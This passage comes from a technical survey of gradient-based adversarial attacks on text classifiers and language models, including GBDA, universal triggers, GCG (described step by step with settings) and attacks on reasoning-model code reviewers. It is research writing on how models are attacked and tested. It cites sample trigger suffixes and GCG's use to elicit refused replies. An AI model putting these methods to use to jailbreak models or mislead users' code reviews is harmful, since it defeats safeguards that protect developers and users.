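Guo and colleagues also tested whether people notice the edits. Crowd workers had ten seconds to pick the altered snippet from a pair. They were right 76 per cent of the time for GBDA and 78 per cent for BAE, a black-box attack that uses a language model to suggest replacement words. Guessing would give 50 per cent. GBDA's edits were about as noticeable as BAE's, but BERT's accuracy under GBDA was less than half its accuracy under BAE.

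### Reusing the distribution on other classifiers

An attacker can sample as many variants of a text as they like from GBDA's table, whereas HotFlip produces only one, so the attacker has to start again if it fails on another classifier. Guo and colleagues optimised tables on GPT-2, then submitted up to 1,000 samples per text to a BERT classifier until one succeeded. They needed only BERT's labels, while the black-box attacks they compared with also used its probabilities. BERT's accuracy on AG's News fell to 8.8 per cent after an average of 107 queries, against 10.6 per cent and 213 queries for BERT-Attack. The 107 queries exclude the optimisation on GPT-2, which requires full access to that model.

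The same tables lowered the accuracy of two other models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, to 7.5 and 10.7 per cent on AG's News. Guo and colleagues conclude that the tables capture weaknesses that many transformers share. An attacker does not need the target's training data. Tables optimised on a GPT-2 trained on Yelp reviews cut the accuracy of a BERT trained on IMDB reviews from 93.0 to 11.1 per cent, while transfer in the reverse direction left accuracy at 26.1 per cent.

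Weakening the similarity penalty made the altered texts transfer better but changed their meaning more. On AG's News, the cosine similarity between original and altered texts was 0.80 in the direct attack on BERT and 0.69 in the transferred attack.

### Comparison with swap-by-swap search

GBDA optimises every position together, so it can find combined effects that a search making one edit at a time can miss. It also takes the gradient at many points between tokens, so it depends less on the slope at the original text. But it needs a large table, with 6 million entries for 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. It can only replace tokens, because an insertion would shift all the rows after it. The sampled tokens may also change when they are converted to text and tokenised again. GBDA once produced "jui" and "cy", which the tokeniser read back as "juic" and "y". About 2 per cent of tokens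 changed in this way, and Guo and colleagues computed their accuracies on the re-tokenised text.

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared several attacks on the same BERT classifiers, limiting changes to a quarter of the words. On SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford film reviews, HotFlip succeeded on 56.1 per cent of texts and GBDA on 85.7 per cent. On AG's News the figures were 49.3 and 70.3 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because GBDA can choose from the whole vocabulary while word-level HotFlip restricts its candidates.

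Hou and colleagues' own attack, TextGrad, optimises one set of probabilities for which positions to change and another for which replacements to use, chosen from a language model's suggestions. At each step it draws 20 real texts and averages their gradients, so the classifier never receives a mixture of tokens. Hou and colleagues also ran a greedy word-by-word search on the same suggestions, which allows a cleaner comparison. The greedy search succeeded on 87.8 per cent of SST-2 texts and 60.4 per cent of AG's News items, while TextGrad succeeded on 93.5 and 74.5 per cent. Joint optimisation seems to help more on the news items. TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per SST-2 text, GBDA took 11.4, and TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack, took 1.0.

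Against a BERT hardened with a defence called ASCC, GBDA had a success rate of only 27.7 per cent on SST-2, while TextGrad and a gradient-free attack both reached about 92 per cent. Testing only with GBDA would have made the defence look effective. ASCC trains on altered embeddings, which may give GBDA a misleading gradient because GBDA relies on blended embeddings. That can't be the whole explanation, since GBDA still reached 83.9 per cent against another defence that trains on altered embeddings.

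### Training a generator against a substitute

Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, used the Gumbel-softmax without any access to the target's weights. Their attack, DILMA, adjusts a language model that rewrites the text, instead of a table of scores. The generator reads the original and proposes tokens for every position. DILMA draws real tokens from these proposals and computes the gradient as if it had used the mixture. It passes the rewritten text to a substitute classifier, a small recurrent network trained on half of the data, and to a second network that estimates how many words have changed. The loss is

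$$L = \beta\,(1-D)^2 - \ln(1-C_y)$$

where $D$ is the estimated number of changes and $C_y$ is the substitute's probability for the correct label. The loss is lowest when the substitute is wrong after exactly one change. Gradient descent updates the generator's last layers, and the attacker finally submits the rewrite that fools the substitute with the fewest changes.

The attack lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 from 94 to 53 per cent, while HotFlip lowered it only to 92 per cent. On AG's News, the attack lowered accuracy only to 86 per cent, or to 82 per cent without the distance term. Much of the drop on SST-2 did not require optimisation, since sampling rewrites from the untuned generator lowered accuracy to 72 per cent.

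Rewriting whole sentences also makes it easy to change the correct label. One example turns "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy", which is no longer a negative review. When crowd workers labelled 200 SST-2 sentences, they recovered the original label about 70 per cent of the time for DILMA and 72 per cent for HotFlip, so label changes weren't obviously more common with DILMA. However, DILMA's altered texts were easier for a trained detector to spot than HotFlip's on three of the four datasets.

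### Projected gradient descent

The Gumbel-softmax makes individual draws nearly one-hot, but the underlying probabilities can stay spread over several tokens. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) drops both the noise and the softmax. It applies gradient descent directly to the mixture weights and projects them back into the allowed set after each step.

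Suppose a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1. The repair, or projection, finds the nearest valid set of weights by subtracting the same amount from each and setting negative results to zero. Here it subtracts 0.1 and gets 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A second projection limits how mixed the weights may be, as measured by one minus the sum of their squares. These weights measure 0.48, so a limit of 0.32 would change them to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. After every step, the attacker takes the heaviest token at each position, runs the model on that real text and keeps the best text so far. Additional weights gradually add or remove whole positions, so the text can change in length.

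Geisler and colleagues tested projected gradient descent on chat models instead of classifiers, adding a suffix to a prompt to make a fixed target string more likely as output. They compared it with GBDA and with GCG, a swap-based attack that checks its candidates by running the model. On Vicuna 7B, with 60 seconds per prompt, projected gradient descent succeeded on 87 per cent of prompts, GCG on 83 per cent and GBDA on 40 per cent. GCG completed 0.3 steps per second. Projected gradient descent completed about 28, with its time averaged over 25 prompts run in parallel.

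The projections cut the candidates at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10, but the method sometimes needed many steps to find a better real text. Good mixtures are much easier to find than good token sequences, and later work measures how much of an attack's effect is lost when the mixture is converted to tokens.

Later variants change the repair step. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) sets the limit on mixing according to the difference in loss between the mixture and the real text. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), which is about text generation, argues that ordinary distance is a poor measure for probabilities near zero, which most tokens should have. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) avoids that distance by multiplying each weight by a positive factor and rescaling.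 But this never makes a weight exactly zero, so the method lacks the automatic pruning that Geisler and colleagues valued.

### Tests on current classifiers

Recent tests of text classifiers mostly use attacks that need no gradient, partly because some of the models tested don't give access to one. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as classifiers that return only a label, so it compares only attacks that work from labels. *LBA* (2026) does the same with three large language models on film and Yelp reviews. GBDA could still attack such models through transfer, as it did when it attacked BERT with text optimised on GPT-2, but neither comparison includes it.

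Researchers also leave GBDA out when they test small open models. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) mentions GBDA but compares its own genetic search with BAE and with A2T, which uses gradients only to rank words by importance. In the best case, the genetic search lowered accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 per cent, while BAE lowered it to 27.6 per cent, but the genetic search changed almost twice as many words as BAE.

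The computation required may be another reason. *SPARTA* (2025) adapts GBDA to attack a model that marks the part of an image described in a text. Finding good settings took about 31 hours on 24 data-centre GPUs.

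## Universal triggers and GCG: using the gradient as a shortlist

GBDA optimises mixtures of tokens, so it doesn't depend on the slope at a single text. An attacker can instead keep real tokens and use HotFlip's swap estimate only to shortlist swaps, then run the model on shortlisted texts and keep the one that works best. This takes many more forward passes than HotFlip, but a poor estimate does less harm.

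### One phrase for every input

HotFlip needs a new search for each text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for a universal trigger, a short phrase that pushes a classifier towards one chosen label whatever text follows it. The search requires the model's gradients, but anyone can then use the trigger without them, for example by pasting it in front of a review.

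If $a$ is the trigger, $x$ is a text from the dataset and $\tilde y$ is the chosen label, the search minimises the average loss

$$\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\ln p(\tilde y \mid a, x)\big]$$

To attack a sentiment classifier, Wallace and colleagues put "the the the" in front of a batch of reviews and averaged the gradient over the batch, which gave them a swap estimate for every vocabulary word at each of the three positions. A word that helps on some reviews but hurts on others ranks low because its effects cancel out in the average. Working from left to right, they ran the classifier on the batch with each of the 20 best-ranked words for a position and kept the word with the lowest measured loss. Testing several candidates produced much stronger triggers than taking the top-ranked word.

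The classifier was a recurrent network trained on the Stanford film reviews. The researchers barred sentiment words from the triggers, since a trigger such as "awful" would prove little. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of the text lowered the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46 per cent and a ten-word trigger to 13 per cent.

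Triggers can also expose what a classifier has learned from its training data. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. One SNLI model correctly labelled 89.46 per cent of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. When Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, the model labelled 99.43 per cent of those pairs as contradictions. Using "championship" instead lowered accuracy on the same pairs to 0.06 per cent, mostly by changing the model's prediction to "neutral", so the effect is not limited to words like "nobody" that arguably change what the sentence means.

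The triggers work partly because of the dataset. Of all the words in SNLI's second sentences, "nobody" is the most strongly associated with the contradiction label. When Wallace and colleagues chose words by that association alone, without a gradient, the words worked nearly as well. One of them, "no", lowered accuracy to 2.26 per cent. The gradient search had therefore found a flaw in the dataset that researchers could also find by counting words. The shared training data also helps explain why the triggers worked on a third model, which the researchers had left out of the search.

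A reader would immediately notice most of these phrases. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) argues that simple checks can catch ungrammatical strings such as "zoning tapping fiennes", and searches for triggers that sound natural.

### The GCG algorithm

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, for much larger models. GCG became known for finding suffixes that made chat models give replies their developers had trained them to refuse. The algorithm itself works with any differentiable loss, including a classifier's. It usually changes only a block of tokens at the end of the text, and each step goes as follows:

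1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current text. This gives a gradient entry for every vocabulary token at every position in the block.
2. At each position, list the $k$ tokens whose entries predict the lowest loss.
3. Build $B$ candidate texts. For each one, pick a position at random, pick a token at random from that position's list, and make only that swap.
4. Run a forward pass on every candidate to measure its loss.
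5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from it.

Here the loss is low when the model gives the output the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to reduce it, whereas HotFlip tries to increase the loss on the correct label. Step 5 compares the candidates only with one another, so the loss can go up if they are all worse than the current text.

Zou and colleagues used a block of 20 tokens, with $k=256$, $B=512$ and 500 steps. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 640,000 single-token swaps. The gradient is used to narrow these to 5,120, and each step tests about a tenth of those. A full run needs 500 backward passes and 256,000 forward passes, so the forward passes account for nearly all the computation.

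Suppose a topic classifier correctly labels an item about a central bank as Business, and the attacker wants it to answer World. The attacker adds the filler "x x x" to the end. The classifier gives World a probability of 0.05, which is a loss of 3.0. One step's batch includes these candidates:

| Swap | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| first "x" to "embassy" | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| second "x" to "treaty" | 1.4 | 3.2 |
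| third "x" to "border" | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| first "x" to ";" | 2.3 | 2.7 |

HotFlip would choose "embassy", which raises the probability of World to 0.07. GCG chooses "border", which raises it to 0.12. The second-ranked swap, "treaty", would have made the attack worse.

### Why measuring the loss helps

GCG can work with a ranking as weak as the one Cardoso and colleagues found. Suppose that only one shortlisted swap in a hundred lowers the loss and that the ranking doesn't help to find it. An attacker who takes the top-ranked swap succeeds 1 per cent of the time. GCG instead tests a random batch of 512 swaps with forward passes, and the probability that at least one of them lowers the loss is $1 - 0.99^{512}$, or 99.4 per cent. If only one swap in a thousand lowers the loss, the probability is still 40 per cent.

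The gradient therefore doesn't have to be exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's internal state, using a linear formula fitted beforehand. GCG can tolerate the prediction errors because it still chooses the swap by its true loss, but an attack that follows the predicted gradient directly has no such check. In a one-step attack on the embeddings of Qwen3-4B, using predicted gradients reduced the success rate from 12.6 to 6.8 per cent. The attack ran about twelve times as fast, however, so it still produced more successes per second.

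How the attacker distributes forward passes across positions also matters. AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, also measures the loss of shortlisted swaps, but it picks one position first and tests swaps only there, whereas GCG spreads the candidates over all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two with the same number of forward passes, on a task where the model had to output a given string exactly. GCG succeeded for 88 per cent of strings on Vicuna 7B and 57 per cent on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 25 and 3 per cent for AutoPrompt. GBDA never succeeded on either model. GCG's approach probably helps because it doesn't waste a step when one position has no good swap.

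GCG can still get stuck, since it follows a single text and makes one swap at a time. Cardoso and colleagues found that its success depended strongly on the starting text, and runs from different starts often ended with very different losses. Their method, ADAPT, begins with a beam search and then improves several separate groups of texts. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, got similar final losses from different starts. The difference may come from the task, since many phrases can fool a weak sentiment classifier, while a single feature inside a language model may respond to only a few.

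Researchers have since altered almost every step of the algorithm. *TROPT* (2026) is a framework for comparing 14 such optimisers. They include MAC, which adds momentum from earlier gradients, GASLITE, which averages gradients and changes several positions at once, and variants that don't use the gradient. The framework's implementation of GCG discards candidates whose tokens would change if their text were tokenised again, as happens with some of GBDA's candidates.

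### Larger classifiers and longer attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used GCG to test whether larger classifiers are harder to fool. They started with Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. They replaced the layer that scores the next token with one that scores two labels, then trained each model on 20,000 examples per task. The resulting classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

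The attack searched for a separate ten-token suffix for each text, testing 128 candidates per step. One suffix, appended to a legitimate message about a failed data download, began "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Their natural tasks included spam detection and the sentiment of IMDB reviews. They also used two synthetic tasks. In WordLength, the model decides which of two words is longer, and in PasswordMatch, it decides whether two strings are identical. The prompts for both include an instruction to ignore anything that follows, so the suffix can't change the correct answer. For the other tasks, the researchers checked this by hand on a sample.

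The effect of model size depended on the task. On IMDB, ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest classifier on almost every review and the largest on less than 20 per cent. On spam, the success rate was higher against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. The researchers ran only two steps on WordLength, to keep the success rate away from 0 and 100 per cent, so the rates can't be compared between tasks. In Qwen2.5, a newer family, larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

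The effect of attack compute was much more regular. Howe and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of the compute, and fitted straight lines. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the compute, a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ means that

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b \kappa^a$$

Doubling the compute multiplies the odds of success by $2^a$. With $a=1$, for example, a success rate of 10 per cent would rise to 18 per cent. To compare models fairly, they expressed compute as a fraction of each model's pretraining compute. A given number of GCG steps is the same fraction for Pythia models of every size, because they were all trained on the same amount of text.

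On IMDB and spam, the slope was generally lower for larger Pythia models, so extra compute helped the attacker less. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, the slope hardly depended on size. A larger model can therefore be easier to fool at one attack strength even if extra compute helps the attacker less against it, which is a good reason to test at several strengths.

Adversarial training improved robustness more than increasing model size alone. On several tasks, five rounds of training on GCG's suffixes cut the attack's success rate from above 90 to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation. At every size tested, the attacker could offset a doubling of training compute by less than doubling the attack compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage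 if the trend continues.

The training also worked best against the attack it had used. When the attacker placed the tokens nine-tenths of the way through the spam prompt instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model size was reliably robust. Training on random suffixes was much less effective than training on optimised ones. It reduced GCG's success against small models from above 95 to below 75 per cent, and larger models benefited less.

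### From a class label to a target string

A classifier's loss depends on the probability of a single label, but a language model writes its answer as a series of tokens. To attack it in the same way, the attacker chooses a target string $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and adds up the losses of its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

If the target is a single label word, this loss is the same as the classifier's. Suppose the target is "World" followed by the end-of-turn marker, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80, and the model would write the whole target with probability 0.45.

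The second probability is conditional on "World" already being in the text. The attacker's program feeds the target to the model as if the model had written it, so one forward pass gives the probability of every token in the target. Because the program doesn't sample any tokens, it can backpropagate from these probabilities to the prompt. But the attacker must decide in advance exactly what the model should write.

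Zou and colleagues used a fixed opening for the reply as the target and left the rest unspecified, expecting the model to continue as it had begun. They point out that a long target requires one wording when the model might be more likely to produce another that would work just as well. A target of only one token is too loose, because a suffix may elicit that token by changing the subject.

### Testing target strings on false passages

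Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, compared such choices on a harmless task. They gave language models a passage with a false statement, such as that the BBC developed macOS, and then asked about it. They kept only the questions on which the model gave its own answer, in this case Apple, instead of the passage's. They then used GCG to find 20 tokens that, placed after the passage, would make the model give the passage's answer. The target was that answer followed by a full stop and the end-of-turn marker. The search started from the letter "x" repeated 20 times and ran for 100 steps.

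The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer, as a percentage:

| Text after the passage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 random tokens | 29.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Best of ten written instructions | 96.0 | 68.9 | 99.4 |
| Optimised suffix | 100 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

An AI judge read every response in full, because models often name the passage's answer in order to deny it. A simple text search for that answer would have counted 97.6 per cent of Llama's responses as successes even without a suffix.

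A suffix could produce these figures by spelling out the answer, without making the model use the passage. To test this, Dinh Ho and colleagues kept each suffix and blanked out the answer in the passage. The models then gave that answer only 12 to 15 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the answer with another name, Llama gave the new name in 90.3 per cent of cases, Mistral in 73.6 and Gemma in 59.4. The suffixes therefore worked mainly by making the models follow the passage, although the optimisation target was only a particular answer.

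Replacing the full stop and end marker in the target with the word "because" lowered the success rate on the same 60 questions from 100 to 75 per cent. The median answer length grew from one word to 88, and in the failures the model gave the passage's answer, then argued against it and abandoned it. The end marker was essential for Gemma but made almost no difference for the other two models. The researchers tried to discourage such retractions by adding a penalty on the model's own answer, but this lowered the success rate from 99.6 to about 82 per cent.

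A low loss did not guarantee success either. In one case the attack was meant to make Llama say that the main character of *Their Eyes Were Watching God* is Zora Neale Hurston, who wrote the novel. The average loss per token fell to 0.008, yet the model correctly answered Janie Crawford. Dinh Ho and colleagues explain that the target fixes only the first tokens of the reply. That explains why the model sometimes gives the target answer and then withdraws it, but this reply doesn't begin with the target. Perhaps the suffix split into different tokens in the final test.

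The suffixes also had limited effect beyond what the loss covered. When the search optimised a suffix for a single question, Llama gave the answer that followed from the false statement only 16.3 per cent of the time when asked about a consequence, such as the country where the developer of macOS is based. Adding several questions of this kind to the loss raised the figure to 68.4 per cent on questions that the search had not used. When the researchers repeated the original question, Llama gave the passage's answer again in only 17.4 per cent of the cases where it had given it the first time.

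One can also optimise a single suffix for many passages by summing their gradients and losses. Zou and colleagues got better results on their task by starting with one prompt and adding another only after solving the first. Dinh Ho and colleagues found the opposite for two of their three models. Gemma's success rate on new passages was 80.0 per cent when they added passages gradually and 90.8 per cent when they included all 20 from the start. Their rule for adding a passage considered only the first token of the answer, so passages that the suffix had already solved could delay the addition of the rest.

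The researchers found the same dependence on the first token when they measured where a successful written instruction changes the output. When the model had to answer in one word, nearly all of the effect fell on the first token, where the instruction raised the probability of the wanted token by 0.72 to 0.94. When the model could answer freely, the median position at which the wanted token first appeared was about 22 tokens into the output. They looked for an opening phrase that would lead the model to that token, like the one Zou and colleagues used for their task, but found none. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and a target string that covers only the answer specifies none of them.

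## Why the gradient stops at a chain of thought: the case of a code reviewer

A developer who finds a program online may ask a reasoning model whether the code has a security flaw. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict, "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", so it acts as a classifier with two labels. Whoever published the code can rename a function without changing what the program does, so the correct verdict stays the same. Against an ordinary classifier, an attacker would choose the new name by differentiating the verdict with respect to the code. When the verdict comes after a chain of thought, that derivative captures only part of the new name's effect on the verdict.

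### Two effects of one edit

Let $x$ be the prompt, including the code, $y$ a verdict and $c$ a chain. As with the news topics earlier, the probability of the verdict is a sum over chains:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses the same sum and distinguishes it from the probability that the model gives $y$ when it answers without a chain of thought. An attacker who optimises against that probability is therefore attacking a different function from the sum.

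By the product rule, the gradient of the sum has two parts:

$$\nabla_x p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\nabla_x p(y \mid x, c)}_{\text{answer term}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\,\nabla_x p(c \mid x)}_{\text{chain term}}$$

The answer term covers changes in the verdict for a given chain, and the chain term covers changes in which chain the model writes. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same split for the gradient with respect to a model's weights, and uses that gradient to train models to reason.

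Suppose that the code is safe, so that "vulnerable" is an error, and that the model can write only two chains. The sound chain correctly notes that a function checks the balance before it pays out. The faulty chain has the two steps in the wrong order. The attacker then renames the function, which moves 0.2 of probability from the sound chain to the faulty one:

| | Probability of the chain | "Vulnerable" after this chain | Contribution to the error |
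|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, old name | 0.9 | 2% | 1.8% |
| Faulty chain, old name | 0.1 | 95% | 9.5% |
| Sound chain, new name | 0.7 | 2% | 1.4% |
| Faulty chain, new name | 0.3 | 95% | 28.5% |

The error rate rises from 11.3 to 29.9 per cent. Now suppose that the attacker records one sampled chain and holds it fixed while searching for edits. Nine times out of ten this is the sound chain. The attacker backpropagates from the verdict to the code. The gradient passes through the model's internal states at each position of the chain, because those states depend on the code, but the words of the chain are constants. After the sound chain, the probability of "vulnerable" is 2 per cent with either name, so the gradient shows no change. Recording the faulty chain would not help, because the probability after it is 95 per cent with either name.

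The attacker may also choose the wrong edit. Suppose that a second name does not change the chains but raises the error after the sound chain from 2 to 5 per cent. It raises the overall error rate by only 2.7 points, compared with 18.6 for the first name. But it is the only one of the two that has any effect when measured along the recorded sound chain.

One forward pass also gives the probability of the recorded chain, and the attacker can differentiate that too. In the example, this would show that the new name makes the sound chain less likely, but not what the model would write instead. It might write another sound chain in different words, which would lead to the same verdict. To find out how the name affects the verdict, the attacker has to sample many chains and weight each by the verdict it leads to, which is how policy gradients estimate the chain term.

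*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves the general rule for computations that mix smooth functions with random draws. A draw blocks the path from the input to the result, and the full gradient needs an extra term for every draw whose probabilities depend directly on the input, which in a chain of thought is every token.

### How much of the effect goes through the chain

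If edits acted mainly through the answer term, the missing chain term would hardly matter. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured one kind of edit's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through the chain. They gave language models multiple-choice questions and added a hint, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured an option the model had not chosen. For the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the chain the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they left out the hint but inserted the chain the model had written with it. In both cases they measured the change in the probability of the hinted option.

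Even chains that did not mention the hint carried part of its influence. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 8B on two of the sets and smaller for Gemma 3 4B on two. The form of the hint mattered more. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint gave the answer in a metadata tag, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint consisted of black squares beside the suggested option and beside the correct options in worked examples. For an edit like the black squares, a gradient along a recorded chain would miss the larger part of the effect.

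The two effects can also oppose each other. In Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, the metadata hint produced chains that made the hinted option less likely. An edit that looks strong when tested on a recorded chain may therefore have less effect when the model writes its own chain. The exact split is uncertain because the AI judge that checked whether chains mentioned the hint was often wrong. A hint in plain English may also act differently from an edit chosen by gradient.

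Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced how the indirect effect builds up. They used 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model noticeably more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain written with the hint, cut it off after each sentence in turn, and had the model finish each piece 100 times with the hint removed from the question. Longer pieces led to the hinted answer more often, and the rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is about to recheck its work, also appeared 30 per cent less often in chains written with the hint. If a function name works the same way, no single token in the chain carries its effect, so an attacker has no obvious token to target.

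### Obstacles to the full gradient

Sampling has no useful derivative. Suppose the next word in the code reviewer's chain is "before" with probability 0.60 and "after" with probability 0.40. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "before" if the number is below 0.60. An edit that lowers the probability to 0.59 changes the word only if the number falls between 0.59 and 0.60. For any other number, the word stays the same and its derivative is zero. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) takes the gradient of every sampling operation to be zero. Always choosing the most probable word doesn't help, because the choice stays the same until another word becomes more probable, and then it changes abruptly. Only the average over many runs changes smoothly. In this example, the edit lowers the share of runs that produce "before" from 60 to 59 per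 cent.

GBDA avoids the same problem in the input by replacing tokens with mixtures. If the chain used mixtures too, the model would read one at every step, each computed from all the mixtures before it. The gradient would then exist but might be of little use. Schulman and colleagues warn that derivatives taken through samples become very noisy when small changes grow from step to step, as they do in many processes that run over time.

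A recorded chain also becomes less representative of what the model would write with every edit, because the model generated it for the original code. Suppose that an edit lowers the probability of each token in a 1,000-token chain by 1 per cent. The model is then about 23,000 times less likely to generate that exact chain, since $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. It may still reach the same conclusion in other words, but the attacker can't tell from the recorded chain whether it does.

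The same problem comes up in training. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) stores a chain for every question and has to keep updating the stored chains. Each change to the model's parameters alters which chains are likely, so old chains would bias the gradient. An attacker changes the prompt instead of the parameters, but this also alters which chains are likely, so old chains would bias the attacker's gradient too.

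Text that a model would not have written can also influence it less. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into chains in which a model was deciding whether to expose private information. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains hardly changed the decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point changed it much more, and some eliminated the behaviour. An attacker who optimises along a stale chain may therefore be measuring how the model responds to text that it would partly ignore.

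Chains also differ from run to run, even when the program always takes the most probable token. Computers round the results of additions, so a sum can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding determines which one the program takes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two runs whose texts differed from one token on: in the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while in the second, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

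Yuan and colleagues ran models on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its responses to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B, which does not reason at length, were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on this test disappeared. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware the same and only switched between two 16-bit formats, which changed the output for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and test.

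An attacker can't even rely on a fixed prompt to produce the same chain of thought each time. GCG runs its candidates in large batches, but the developer's program may run the same prompt in a small batch or on a different processor, which can change how numbers are rounded. An edit that succeeded once during the search may have succeeded because of how rounding settled a near-tie between tokens.

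Long chains take a lot of memory because backpropagation has to store intermediate results for every token between the code and the verdict. They also take a lot of time because each trial edit to the code changes the internal states at all later positions, so the program has to recompute them. In an appendix to *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) judge it infeasible to optimise an answer across the chain that precedes it, because chains sometimes exceed 1,000 tokens. This is a judgement about the size of the search, not a measured limit.

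Sampling new chains instead of reusing recorded ones takes even more computation. Suppose the attacker wants to confirm the rise from 11.3 to 29.9 per cent by running the reviewer on both versions of the code. With 20 runs each, the standard error of the difference is 12.4 points, so the attacker could easily miss a real rise of 18.6 points. With 100 runs each, it is 5.6 points, which is small enough to detect the rise reliably. But testing 512 candidates, the number GCG tests in one step, with 100 runs each takes 51,200 chains. At 1,000 tokens per chain, the model must generate about 51 million tokens per step, whereas GCG with a fixed target string needs only 512 forward passes.

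A target string would remove the need to sample, but the attacker doesn't know which string to choose. Placing the verdict directly after the prompt gives only the probability that the model answers instantly. If the target is a complete faulty chain, the model is extremely unlikely to write those exact 1,000 tokens, and countless other faulty chains would serve the attacker just as well. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see this as a general difference between classifiers and language models. An attacker can increase a classifier's loss on the correct label, whereas researchers attacking a language model optimise a stand-in, such as the fixed opening that Zou and colleagues used. Part of their argument is that some goals, such as getting harmful output, are hard to define. That part doesn't apply to the code reviewer, whose verdict is either right or wrong, but the attacker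 still lacks a short string that reliably leads to the wrong verdict.

### A function name that the model copies

In *When LLMs Copy to Think*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such a piece of text in the middle of the chain. Reasoning models that analyse code tend to repeat names from it, in phrases like "Looking at the function Deposit". An attacker who chooses the name therefore also chooses a few tokens of the chain. The model predicts its next token immediately after these, and recent tokens tend to influence a prediction most. Li and colleagues call this a copy-guided attack. They assume that the attacker can edit the code and has the model's weights, but can't change the user's instruction or the way the program picks tokens.

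Call the instruction $i$, the code before the name $b$, the name $n$ and the code after it $a$. The model then writes the beginning of a chain, $r$, and copies the name. If $w$ is the text that the attacker wants next, the loss for one instruction and one beginning is

$$\mathcal{L}(i, r, n) = -\ln p(w \mid i, b, n, a, r, n)$$

The name appears once in the code and once in the chain. The program supplies the chain's beginning and the copied name without sampling anything, so the attacker can differentiate the loss with respect to both copies.

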